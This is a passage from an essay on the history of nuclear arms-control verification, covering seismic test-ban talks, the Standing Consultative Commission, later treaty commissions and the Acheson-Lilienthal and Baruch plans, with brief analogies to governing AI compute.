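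Later measurements allow a rough check of these numbers. Richards and Zavales give a 1981 formula for the Nevada test site that puts a one-kiloton explosion at magnitude 3.92. They also give a modern count of about 7,500 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more. Earthquakes are usually about ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so about 9,000 a year would be at least as large as a one-kiloton test in Nevada, which is close to the 1958 estimate. At the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, the same explosion has a magnitude of about 4.45, and the number falls to about 2,700. The Soviet figure was therefore close for the site where the Soviets later did most of their testing, though this was partly luck. They had reached it by discarding measurements from Nevada, and the magnitude scales have changed since.

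The cavity theory caused the most bitterness. Hans Bethe, a physicist who supported a ban, presented it together with Latter, who opposed one. Fedorov asked whether Latter had come to help or to prevent an end to weapons tests. After several meetings the Soviet scientists accepted the theory's mathematics but said nobody had shown that it worked in practice. The group reached no joint conclusion on the main issues and attached separate American, British and Soviet statements to its report.

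Barth found that the scientists split entirely by nationality on the technical disputes, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether to have a ban. He found no American instruction to exaggerate the differences, and no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments. The data were uncertain enough that honest people could interpret them differently, and each delegation settled on the interpretation that suited its government.

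### The weapons laboratories

Some of the leading opponents of a test ban worked at the laboratories that designed the bombs. The best known was Edward Teller of Livermore. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, wanted Teller on the 1958 delegation and proposed Lawrence only after others strongly resisted. Livermore scientists in Geneva kept in touch with Teller by cable and telephone anyway. At Teller's suggestion, RAND began work on concealing explosions, and Latter had written a book with him. Livermore also paid for a study that concluded on-site inspectors would have little chance of finding radioactive proof of an underground test.

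The AEC added to the confusion by first announcing that seismographs had detected Rainier from no more than 250 miles away. It corrected the distance to about 2,300 miles after scientists protested.

But the big-hole theory, that exploding a bomb in a large cavity would muffle it, was sound physics, whatever its sponsors wanted. Bethe had presented a paper at the Conference of Experts in which he claimed to prove that this was impossible. In 1959 he admitted that his calculations had been wrong and explained the theory to the Soviets himself, though he said he was "deeply embarrassed" to imply that they would cheat on such a scale. American tests with chemical explosives in 1960 confirmed that cavities muffle explosions, by a factor of less than 300.

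Teller and his colleagues probably influenced which questions scientists studied more than the answers they reached. They had money and a motive to look for ways of evading a ban, while seismologists before the Berkner panel had little money to look for ways of enforcing one. This influence did not amount to capture, because Killian also turned to scientists with other views.

Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, gave the most misleading estimates. In 1959 he told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s the number was about zero, according to Richards and Zavales. Wolfgang Panofsky, another member of the 1959 delegation, told Congress in 1960 that the uncertainty in estimates of small earthquakes had always been larger than the change caused by the Hardtack data, and that Americans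 had probably made too much of the new results.

### Evidence the other side could refuse

During the 1959 talks, the Americans tried to settle the argument about seismographs with an experiment. They built an instrument to the Soviet reading of the specification and set it up in Oklahoma beside one like those used for Hardtack. A small earthquake occurred within eight hours, and the American type recorded the first movement much more clearly. The Soviets still rejected the Hardtack data. They had not helped to choose the site, install the instruments or read the results.

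Three months later, the Americans in turn rejected a Soviet result. Soviet engineers had set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia, now Kyrgyzstan, and reported that the seismic waves were as strong as those from a five-kiloton nuclear explosion under Rainier's conditions. Latter objected that the Soviets had supplied no confirming details. Richards and Zavales think the Soviet report was about right. The result was an early sign that the same yield could produce stronger waves in one place than in another.

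In 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in principle to do research together. The Americans planned to include small nuclear explosions, and the Soviets demanded safeguards to keep the Americans from using them to develop weapons. The Soviet concern was reasonable, since the US Defense Department intended to add studies of weapons effects. The two governments never agreed on the safeguards, and the United States postponed the nuclear explosions indefinitely.

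American officials had meanwhile lost faith in expert groups. In July 1962 Ambassador Arthur Dean told the disarmament conference in Geneva that the United States did not want another technical working group, though the British still did. The Americans preferred to settle the scientific questions at home and then send their scientists to explain the results, which by then favoured the Soviet argument. American seismologists had cut their estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from about 100 a year to 40. They had based the old figure on records from 1932 and 1936.

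The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. More than 1,500 underground tests followed over the next three decades. Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor a complete ban without the Geneva network, and do so as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. Governments did not sign one for almost thirty more years, so doubts about detection cannot have been the only obstacle.

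### The Group of Scientific Experts

In 1976, on a Swedish proposal, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to design and test a worldwide exchange of seismic data. The group was not to judge whether the exchange would be good enough to verify a test ban. This kept its members away from the question that Fisk had been unable to get Washington to answer, and they could keep working through years when their governments were not negotiating a ban.

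The group held three large trials. In 1984 scientists in more than thirty countries exchanged short lists of measurements, such as the time and strength of each signal, over the weather services' circuits. A similar number of countries took part in 1991, when stations also sent full recordings to experimental centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington for processing. A third trial began in 1995 and eventually involved about sixty countries. Its main stations sent their recordings continuously to a single centre near Washington, and other stations supplied theirs on request.

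Negotiators adopted this last design in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Fifty primary seismic stations send data continuously to an International Data Centre, and 120 auxiliary stations send data on request. The total of 170 happens to match the network of 1958. Richards and Zavales put the treaty network's reliable detection limit at about magnitude 3 to 3.5, whereas Romney had expected the denser network that Penney proposed to reach only 4 to 4.5. The centre gives its results to the member states, which decide for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test.

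The trials gave the negotiators a system whose faults they already knew, and many countries had staff who had helped to run it. But ratification was a political decision that the trials could not settle. The treaty has still not entered into force because nine of the states that must ratify it have not done so.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but did not ratify the treaty for years. American officials repeatedly accused the Soviets of probably exceeding the limit. Much of the evidence came from seismic magnitudes, and seismic waves lose less energy beneath Kazakhstan than beneath Nevada. A Soviet test of 150 kilotons would have had a magnitude of about 6.1, according to the formulas that Richards and Zavales report. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula would have estimated its yield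 at about 470 kilotons. The Soviets could object that the formula was wrong, but as long as only they had measured their explosions up close, the Americans had little reason to believe them.

In 1988 each government let the other measure one of its tests. Soviet scientists came to Nevada in August, and American scientists went to the test site near Semipalatinsk in September. One method used a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. Both sides could compare the result with seismic recordings of the same explosion. The two governments signed new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December.

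A government can dismiss its rival's data by attacking the choice of instrument or the honesty of the people who used it. This is harder after a joint experiment, because the government approved the instruments beforehand and would have to dismiss its own scientists' readings too. Handing over data is less effective than experimenting together. In 1959 the Soviets had the American seismograms and still disagreed about how to average them. Joint trials of equipment for monitoring AI chips would have the same advantage as other joint experiments.

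The comparison with 1959 probably makes joint measurement look more effective than it was. By 1988 relations were improving, and both leaders wanted results. The scientists also had an easier task, because they were measuring two announced explosions at known places and did not have to find hidden ones or decide how much cheating a treaty could tolerate. With so few cases, it is hard to say how much of the success was due to the joint measurements and how much to the politics that had made them possible.

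### How much of this needed secrecy?

Delegates to the Conference of Experts negotiated in private but published their conclusions almost at once. The N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report* had given newspaper readers the number and spacing of the proposed posts by 30 August 1958, nine days after the final session. Privacy seems to have helped the delegates compromise. They reached the final deal on the network in informal meetings without records, and the Soviet delegation complained bitterly when someone leaked the dispute about sampling flights to the press. Yet the most violent session that Scoville remembered was also informal. In 1959 the Americans asked for small private meetings. The Soviets agreed only in the last week, and the talks narrowed some differences but left the fundamental ones unresolved.

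Publishing the report's conclusion that a "workable and effective" network was feasible made any later correction look like a retreat from an agreement. It also let Fedorov hold the Americans to figures based on a single explosion.

The secrets the two sides kept from each other did more obvious harm. Neither would reveal how well its detection system worked. Late in the 1958 conference Fedorov announced that the Soviets had detected 32 explosions in the American tests then under way in the Pacific, and gave the time of each. The AEC had announced only 14. The Americans had tried to set off 32, but two of the attempts had failed, so the Western scientists concluded that the Soviets had got the list by some other means, perhaps by listening to American radio traffic from ships. The claim did not convince them that detection was easy.

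The Group of Scientific Experts could work much more openly than the surprise attack delegates because seismic waves cross borders and recordings of earthquakes reveal few military secrets. As Foster told officials after the surprise attack talks, hiding missile bases protected them as well as reinforcing them would have, so any inspection that found the missiles would also have made them easier to destroy.

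## How did standing commissions settle arms treaty disputes in private?

In November 1969, in the second week of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union, the United States proposed a forum for questions about compliance. The talks produced the ABM Treaty and an Interim Agreement that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. The Standing Consultative Commission dealt with both agreements. It first met in 1973, and the two sides began to raise complaints there in early 1975.

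### The founding texts

Article XIII of the ABM Treaty gave the commission seven tasks. The first was to consider questions about compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". A government could therefore ask about unusual activity without accusing the other side of breaking the treaty. The two sides could also use the commission to agree on how to dismantle weapons, discuss accidental interference with each other's satellites, and propose amendments or further limits.

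The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Standing Consultative Commission* (1972) committed the United States and the Soviet Union to at least two sessions a year and allowed either Commissioner to call an extra one. Under the nine short paragraphs of the *Standing Consultative Commission Regulations* (1973), the Commissioners took turns in the chair, told each other in advance what they planned to raise when possible, and could write to each other between sessions. The regulations set no deadline for an answer and provided no neutral chairman, vote or joint staff, so the two sides could settle a complaint only by agreeing.

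Neither side could publish the proceedings unless both Commissioners consented, but the Americans did not regard this rule as absolute. Sidney Graybeal, the first American Commissioner, and his successor, Robert Buchheim, explained it at a secret hearing transcribed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). Graybeal said the negotiating record made clear that neither Commissioner could stop the US government from publishing the proceedings if it decided that doing so was in its interest. A few minutes earlier, the committee's chairman, Frank Church, had understood Buchheim to say the opposite. One of the Soviets' formal complaints was about privacy.

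Six congressional committees received a record of any understanding the commission reached, but not the minutes of the meetings where American officials decided what to raise there. Buchheim argued that privacy made the exchanges candid. He said the Soviets would put up with almost any language in a confidential meeting, where delegates did use the word "cheating", but the Soviets reacted badly to hearing it in public.

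The commission spent little of its time on complaints and most of it on routine matters, such as exchanging lists of dismantled weapons and writing the rules for dismantling them.

### How a complaint moved through the system

A Defense Department paper from January 1976 describes how the American government handled a suspected violation. In the White House memorandum *SALT Compliance*, Connor (1976) returned the paper to the National Security Adviser with President Ford's comment that it "may answer responsible critics".

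Small groups from the State Department, the Defense Department, the CIA, the arms control agency and the National Security Council staff first compared new intelligence with the text of the agreements. They showed the intelligence to only a few policy officials in each department. If something looked wrong, a compliance working group decided whether it raised a question under the agreements. Important or contested cases went to the Verification Panel, a committee of senior officials, and sometimes to the National Security Council. In every case the president decided whether to complain, and whether to do it in the commission or through diplomats. The Carter administration reorganised the committees but kept much the same sequence, judging by the account of its 1978 compliance report in the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*.

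Officials had no written criteria for choosing which cases to raise. Buchheim told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that officials tried to avoid complaints that would endanger intelligence sources, annoy everyone over something trivial, or use up more intelligence resources than the answer was worth. A senior intelligence officer travelled with the delegation and advised the Commissioner on how to ask a question without revealing how the Americans knew to ask it.

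In Geneva the American Commissioner read out a statement, sometimes with only the two Commissioners, their deputies and their executive secretaries in the room. The Soviet delegation consulted Moscow and replied at that session, at the next one or in between. On 8 December 1975 the Americans asked about a new radar on the Kamchatka peninsula, and they had a reply by 19 December. Graybeal inferred from the answers and his counterpart's hints that difficult questions went as high as the Politburo. After a reply, American intelligence checked whether the activity stopped, and the Commissioner then closed the case or kept it open.

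Senator John Glenn saw a weakness in this procedure. An administration that had just spent months persuading the country to accept a treaty would not want to announce that the other side was breaking it, so officials might play down reports of violations before they reached the president. Graybeal replied that unanswered questions would undermine the treaty, so an administration that believed in arms control had every reason to raise them early. Both motives are plausible. Officials could pass a complaint through committees, but nothing in the procedure forced a reluctant president to make one.

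### The SA-5 radar

The ABM Treaty would have meant little if either side could turn its anti-aircraft systems into missile defences. Article VI therefore prohibited both sides from giving the radars of such systems the ability to counter long-range missiles, or testing them "in an ABM mode". In 1973 American intelligence began to detect a new signal during Soviet missile tests. It resembled the signal from the radar of the SA-5, an anti-aircraft system. By early 1975 analysts were reasonably confident that an SA-5 radar was tracking missiles in flight.

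Towards the end of a special session that February, the American delegation told the Soviets that an SA-5 radar might have tracked missiles as they came down towards the test range at Sary Shagan, and asked for an explanation. At the next session the Soviets replied that they had not tested any air-defence radar in an ABM mode, and that the treaty allowed them to use such radars on a test range to measure a missile's path. The Americans had detected no more of this tracking since late February. In late April they said they assumed both sides now considered such tracking inconsistent with the treaty, and offered to close the case. The Soviets later said the case was settled.

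American officials had taken well over a year to make the complaint, and the commission dealt with it in about two months. But the Soviets had admitted nothing, and in 1976 the Pentagon still did not know whether the radar had been measuring tests, as Moscow claimed, or had been part of an attempt to develop a missile defence.

The Americans had also weakened their case. During the treaty negotiations they had declared, without asking the Soviets to agree, that using air-defence radars for range safety or measurement was not prohibited. The Soviet defence closely matched this declaration, and Graybeal told the senators that it "may have hurt us".

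The two governments took ten years to turn the quick settlement into detailed rules. In an agreed statement of November 1978, the Standing Consultative Commission defined which test ranges the treaty covered and dealt with the use of air-defence radars there. The Commissioners returned to the subject in a common understanding of 6 June 1985, which appears with the other published texts in FAS's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Texts*.

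Graybeal nevertheless thought the treaty's negotiators had been wise not to define an "ABM mode" in numbers, because the Soviets could have designed their tests to fall just outside a numerical definition. An AI agreement with an exact limit on computing power would have the same drawback. A vaguer limit would be harder to evade but would give the commission more to argue about.

### Shelters, silos and old launchers

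The Soviets had complaints too, including one about shelters over American missile silos. The Interim Agreement repeated the ABM Treaty's ban on deliberate concealment and its exemption for existing building practices. The United States had put shelters over its Minuteman silos during building work since 1962. In 1972 it began using eight shelters of a new design to protect fresh concrete and welding from the weather while it strengthened the silos. The Soviets objected through diplomats in 1973 and in the commission in January 1975.

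The Americans answered that the shelters had nothing to do with concealment. The Soviets replied that the shelters still hid the work from satellites. Graybeal considered this the only legitimate complaint the Soviets made, and it was still unresolved a year later. In 1977 the Americans made the shelters smaller, after both sides confirmed that neither should cover silos in a way that impeded monitoring. The compromise gave the Soviets a better view without requiring the Americans to admit bad intentions.

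In 1976 the Soviet delegation admitted a breach before the Americans could complain. The Soviets could put new missile launchers on submarines if they dismantled old ones on land, and under the commission's procedures they had four months from the start of a submarine's sea trials to finish dismantling them. They fell behind on about 41 launchers. The delegation blamed technical problems, gave a date for catching up, and agreed that no more submarines with replacement missiles would begin trials until then. Howard Stoertz, a senior CIA officer, thought that such an admission must have needed approval from the highest leadership.

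Graybeal called this the only clear Soviet violation he knew of, and he thought it had given the Soviets no extra working launchers. But the newspaper columnist Jack Anderson, citing CIA documents, reported that they claimed to have finished by June 1976 when they had not, and that the launchers were still there until October. Graybeal said only that they had "eventually" got back on schedule.

Other disputes arose because the negotiators had failed to agree on a rule. In 1972 the Americans wanted to define a "heavy" missile by its volume. The Soviets refused, so the Americans issued their own definition. The Soviets then deployed the SS-19, which had about 50% more volume than the missile it replaced. When the American delegation complained in January 1975, the Soviets pointed out that they had never accepted the definition. In April the Commissioners handed the problem back to the negotiators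 of the next treaty, SALT II. The American complaint could not create a rule, but it probably helped show the negotiators where they needed one, and they used the SS-19 to mark the boundary between light and heavy missiles.

The commission also had trouble with objects that a government might misuse later. In 1973 the Soviets began building silos that they described as underground control posts. The Americans came to believe them but worried that up to 150 such silos could one day hold missiles. They wanted a design change, visible to satellites, that would rule this out. By January 1976 the Soviets had not agreed to one.

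Some complaints seem to have been made mainly to offset the other side's. The Soviets questioned 177 empty American launchers for obsolete missiles. More than 85% no longer belonged to the government, and Church recalled that one in his home state of Idaho now held pesticides and other poisons. Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that a Soviet visitor could have walked up and looked at them. Buchheim estimated that the commission divided its time on compliance about equally between American and Soviet activities, because the Soviets insisted on it. The number of complaints is therefore a poor guide to which side behaved better.

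### Krasnoyarsk

In 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, because one in the interior could also help run a nationwide missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Siberia. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted.

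*Soviet SALT Cheating* (Heritage Foundation, 1983) accused the Reagan administration of being "strangely silent" about the radar. The administration broke its silence in January 1984, when it sent Congress a report listing seven Soviet violations of arms control agreements. John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists replied in the group's newsletter that none of the disputes seemed beyond resolution and that the Soviets had offered to resolve them.

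In 1985 Moscow proposed to stop work at Krasnoyarsk if the Americans gave up modernising their own radars in Greenland and Britain. Washington refused to trade its radars, which it considered legal, for an end to a violation. According to State Department records, the American delegation to the third review of the treaty, in 1988, was instructed to document its position but to "refrain from entering into negotiations" on the outstanding disputes. Rewarding the Soviets for obeying the treaty would have encouraged them to break it again. But because the delegation could not negotiate, it could do little more in the commission than repeat its demand that the violation end.

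The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed in September 1989 to dismantle the radar without conditions. The next month he told the Soviet parliament that the radar violated the treaty. By then Mikhail Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy towards the West in many other ways, and there is little sign that the arguments in Geneva led to the decision.

The SA-5 case had been much easier to settle. The Soviets could stop tracking missiles with a radar without anyone outside the two governments noticing, and could keep denying any wrongdoing. Tearing down a building that satellites had photographed and newspapers had discussed meant publicly admitting a violation. This fits Kurizaki's theory that privacy helps a leader back down only when he can do so unnoticed. It also suggests that a commission should hear complaints early, before a government has spent years and a lot of money on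 what it is asked to abandon.

### Did the commission bury violations?

In a magazine article in late 1977, former Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird accused the Soviets of cheating on arms agreements. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance answered such charges in an 18-page report to the Senate in February 1978. The press article *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics* reports that Vance conceded Moscow had exploited loopholes and gone to the limits of the agreements, but found no clear-cut violations. Much of his evidence came from the commission's secret proceedings, so ordinary readers could not check it.

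Reagan's officials made the charge against the commission itself. Caspar Weinberger, his Secretary of Defense, described it as a carpet under which the government had swept Soviet violations. Reagan was more restrained in a statement reprinted in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*. He said the Soviets had still not corrected their violations, even though the United States had held extensive exchanges in the commission and he had personally raised the subject with Gorbachev in Geneva and Reykjavik.

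The commission's defenders thought the two governments had stopped using it properly. Everard writes in *The SCC and the First Reagan Administration* that the commission's role was heavily downplayed between 1981 and 1985, and that public accusations of cheating made useful discussion harder. Graybeal and the arms control analyst Michael Krepon called it "little known, poorly understood, and centrally important" in *SCC: Neglected Arms Control Tool*, and pointed out that its powers went well beyond hearing complaints. The commission could still produce agreements. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’* reported two in June 1985, one under the ABM Treaty and one under an older agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war.

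The evidence from the 1970s does not suggest that the commission hid violations from the rest of the government. The president approved every complaint, and the committees of Congress received a top-secret history of each one. The Senate Intelligence Committee expected the Soviets to exploit any ambiguity in SALT II and to keep concealing things, but it still judged the commission a valuable place to resolve disputes. Graybeal and Buchheim were less independent witnesses, because they were describing their own work while the Senate considered a new treaty that would have given the commission more to do.

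Weinberger's image of a carpet better describes what the public could see. The details behind the official assurances about Soviet conduct were classified, and Senator Edmund Muskie complained that people were more inclined to believe a specific accusation than a general denial. The commission made this worse by habitually closing cases without deciding who had been right. It stopped the SA-5 tracking but never established what the Soviets had been doing, so a suspicious reader could reasonably count the case as either a success or an unpunished violation.

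At Krasnoyarsk, however, the Americans made the accusation as publicly as they could, and the radar still stood six years later. Publicity could not replace Soviet willingness to comply. Graybeal had made this point in 1979, when he predicted that Moscow would try hard to keep disputes from undermining the agreements as long as it considered them in its interest.

The commission outlasted the Soviet Union. Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine took part from 1993, and at the 55th session, in August 1997, the delegates finished negotiating a boundary between permitted and prohibited missile defences, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *ABM Treaty Demarcation Agreement* (1997). The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation values the commission mainly as a place where Washington and Moscow kept talking when other diplomacy broke down. The commission lost its purpose in June 2002, when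 the United States left the ABM Treaty because it wanted to build a missile defence without the treaty's limits, not because of a complaint about compliance.

### Russia's 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty of 1987, which abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, had its own joint body, the Special Verification Commission. Unlike the Standing Consultative Commission, it was not required to meet regularly. Inspections under the treaty ended in 2001, as planned, and after 2003 the commission did not meet for thirteen years.

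The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a prohibited cruise missile. For several years it withheld the missile's name, partly to protect its sources, and Russia said it did not know which missile the Americans meant. The commission met in November 2016 and December 2017 without result. Shortly before the second meeting, American officials publicly identified the missile as the 9M729. Russia then acknowledged that the missile existed but said its range was less than 500 kilometres.

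American intelligence officials explained in 2018 how they thought Russia had disguised the tests. The treaty allowed a country to test a missile to longer ranges from a fixed launcher if it meant to deploy the missile at sea or in the air. They said Russia had tested the 9M729 that way, then tested the same missile to a shorter range from a mobile launcher. Neither kind of test looked illegal by itself. To prove the violation, the Americans had to show that the missile was the same in both, which meant relying on intelligence they were unwilling to publish in full.

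In January 2019 Russia displayed a launcher and a missile canister to foreign military officers. American officials stayed away, arguing that nobody could tell a missile's range by looking at its canister. Russia had its own complaints, mainly that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could also fire cruise missiles. The United States left the treaty that August.

Like the SA-5 case, the dispute concerned tests that only one side's intelligence services had seen. But in 1975 the Soviets could give up the tracking without losing much, whereas by 2019, according to the US government, Russia had deployed several battalions of the missile. The Special Verification Commission had also gone unused for so long that the delegates had no recent experience of settling smaller problems together.

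### New START and the end of inspections

The New START treaty, in force from February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It set up a Bilateral Consultative Commission, which was supposed to meet at least twice a year and whose proceedings were confidential. The commission had much more information than its Cold War predecessor. By early 2023, according to State Department figures, the two countries had carried out 328 inspections, exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their weapons and held 19 sessions of the commission.

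Under New START, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. Nearly all of the 328 inspections took place in the about nine years before the two sides suspended them in March 2020 because of the pandemic, so the pace was close to the maximum. The sides could take most questions about the numbers and locations of weapons to an inspector instead of making a formal accusation.

Inspections did not settle every dispute. Russia complained for years that its inspectors could not confirm that the United States' conversions of some bombers and submarine missile launchers were permanent. The United States said its procedures met the treaty's requirements. Like the 1970s dispute over control posts, this one was about what a government might later do with equipment that was harmless at the time.

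The system broke down over the war in Ukraine. In August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors from its bases, claiming that Western sanctions and travel restrictions prevented its inspectors from working in the United States. The two governments arranged for the commission to discuss the problem in Cairo that November, but Russia called off the meeting at the last minute. On 21 February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, while promising to respect its numerical limits. The United States later withheld its own data and notifications in response.

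Neither commission's rules provided a way to make a government attend, although the Soviets kept coming to Geneva through the worst years of the early 1980s. Once the inspections and notifications had stopped, each country had to rely mainly on its own satellites and other intelligence, as it had in the 1970s.

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same, but he did not offer to resume inspections. Donald Trump called instead for a new and better treaty. New START expired on 5 February 2026, which also ended the two governments' obligation to meet in its commission.

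## How did secret panels and supplier groups control nuclear and military technology?

The commissions in Geneva supervised limits that two rivals had already accepted. Governments have also tried to control a dangerous technology while only a few of them possessed it. In 1946 a panel of Americans with access to atomic secrets proposed giving the dangerous parts of the atomic industry to an international authority. Later groups aimed for less, with the countries that made a technology agreeing among themselves who could buy it.

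### The Acheson-Lilienthal plan

In January 1946 the United States needed a position for the new United Nations (UN) Atomic Energy Commission. Acheson's committee included General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, but it appointed five consultants who could work on the problem almost full-time. Lilienthal ran a public power company, Robert Oppenheimer had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and the others were executives at Monsanto, General Electric and a telephone company.

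The consultants visited the secret plants and had "unlimited access" to the facts they needed. They recalled in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) that they had started with very different views and expected only to list alternatives. Within about a month they had agreed on the essentials of a plan.

The consultants first concluded that inspectors alone could not enforce a ban on atomic weapons. The same mines and plants can supply power stations or bombs, so an inspector would have to work out what the owner intended. A single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would also have to keep track of scientists and perhaps students. Inspectors who did no research would fall behind and could miss a factory that used an unfamiliar process. The consultants also doubted that capable people would want the job.

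A better approach was to control the bomb by controlling the world's uranium, the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can be turned into bomb material, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start the process. Rich uranium deposits occur only in special geological conditions.

The consultants called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems in making a bomb: obtaining the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, and building the weapon. An Atomic Development Authority under the UN would own or run everything in these categories. Countries and companies could still use radioactive tracers in medicine and run small research reactors. They could also generate power from "denatured" fuel, altered to make it hard to use in a bomb.

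International ownership would make cheating easier to recognise. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to trace its ore to check that it was used for peaceful purposes. A register of large AI data centres could work in a similar way, although an unregistered data centre might have an innocent explanation.

The plan could not stop a government from seizing the Authority's plants on its territory. The consultants wanted to spread the plants among countries so that, if one country seized those on its territory, the others would have plants of their own and time to respond. They estimated that a country that took the fuel from one "safe" power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons.

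### What the consultants disclosed

Other governments could not judge the plan without learning some American secrets. Barnard and his fellow consultants proposed releasing these in stages. UN delegates would first receive mainly theoretical information. The Authority would get practical knowledge as it took over each activity, with bomb design probably last. Acheson's committee thought the first stage might save up to a year for a country that could otherwise build a bomb in five years. The consultants accepted that risk because the delegates had to know enough to tell that nothing important had been withheld. They also expected the American monopoly to end whatever the United States did.

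The State Department published the report on 28 March, twelve days after the consultants finished it, as a basis for discussion, not as official policy. Readers soon questioned whether denaturing was safe. By 9 April Groves had brought together leading scientists from the bomb project to examine the question, according to the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). The doubts were justified, at least for plutonium. In 1962 the United States exploded a bomb made from reactor-grade plutonium, which contains a large share of an isotope that makes a weapon harder to design. The consultants had been too optimistic despite their access to secret information, and publication exposed a weakness in their plan within two weeks.

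### Baruch's negotiating position

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch resented the publication of a plan he had not written. Members of Acheson's committee and the consultants declined to work under him, partly to remain free to criticise him. Baruch's delegation was mostly bankers. According to a note to Admiral Leahy's reply, Baruch wrote to senior generals and admirals for advice on 24 May.

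OSTI's *International control*, a US Energy Department history, reports that Baruch eventually accepted most of the published plan but made one major change, on enforcement. The consultants had left out penalties so as not to suggest that they distrusted the Soviet Union. In his speech to the UN commission on 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for offences such as running a dangerous project without a licence. He also insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the penalties. *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a cable from the Australian foreign minister, quotes Baruch as saying it would be "a deception" to pretend that punishment was a side issue.

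Baruch was right that a treaty without consequences might not deter anyone. But abolishing the veto would not have forced any country to fight a great power. His deputy, Hancock, doubted that Americans would be willing to attack a country with atomic weapons for breaking the rules. Losing the veto would also have meant that Moscow had to trust a Security Council in which it was usually outnumbered.

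On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, counterproposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons first, with existing bombs destroyed within three months and a control system set up afterwards. He also wanted to keep the veto. The next day Truman told a reporter who asked about Baruch's proposal that he endorsed "all the provisions which are in it", according to a transcript from the Truman Library (1946). The president had now publicly defended what the consultants had called "a place to begin".

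In the autumn a technical committee of the UN commission found no scientific reason to think effective control was impossible. The Soviet member called the committee's information "limited and incomplete", since most of it came from the Americans. The commission approved a report based largely on the American plan on 31 December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The talks remained deadlocked until the UN suspended them in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

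Baruch's change made agreement harder, but the original plan would probably have failed too. Gromyko rejected the American proposals as a whole and in their separate parts, and the Soviet Union was already building a bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reviews the years from 1944 to 1951. According to its abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023), radical control schemes can win broad support, but that support can be "tenuous and cynical".

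The consultants had hoped that others would reach the same conclusions if they studied the facts as closely. But no Soviet expert had visited the plants with them or helped them distinguish safe work from dangerous work. Soviet delegates received the finished argument from the United States, a rival that was still the only country with atomic bombs.

### The Oppenheimer panel

By 1952 Acheson was Secretary of State, and he appointed a Panel of Consultants on Disarmament. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) list as members Oppenheimer (who became chairman), Vannevar Bush, Allen Dulles of the CIA, and two others from outside government, Joseph Johnson and John Dickey. McGeorge Bundy, later a national security adviser to two presidents, was the secretary. The panel worked in secret, and the minutes that Bundy sent to Dulles that July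 (Bundy, *Letter to Mr. Allen W. Dulles from McGeorge Bundy*, 1952) did not become public until 2003.

The United States planned to test its first hydrogen device on 1 November 1952, three days before the presidential election. The panel proposed postponing the test because it would commit the next president before he took office, and could end the chance of an agreement with Moscow that neither side would test such weapons. The panel thought such an agreement would need little inspection because a successful hydrogen explosion would be so large that other countries would detect it. A test would also show the Soviets that a hydrogen bomb could work and might leave debris for their scientists to study.

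Officials rejected the proposal, and the United States carried out the test on schedule. The explosion was equivalent to about ten million tons of TNT, roughly 700 times the Hiroshima bomb. Bundy later called the decision a missed chance, but Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, thought Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness.

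The panel had little chance of stopping the test. It advised the State Department on disarmament, but the AEC and the military ran the test, and preparations in the Pacific were well advanced. Secrecy also kept its members from seeking support in Congress or the press. In 1946, by contrast, Baruch had felt bound by the consultants' plan largely because the public had read it.

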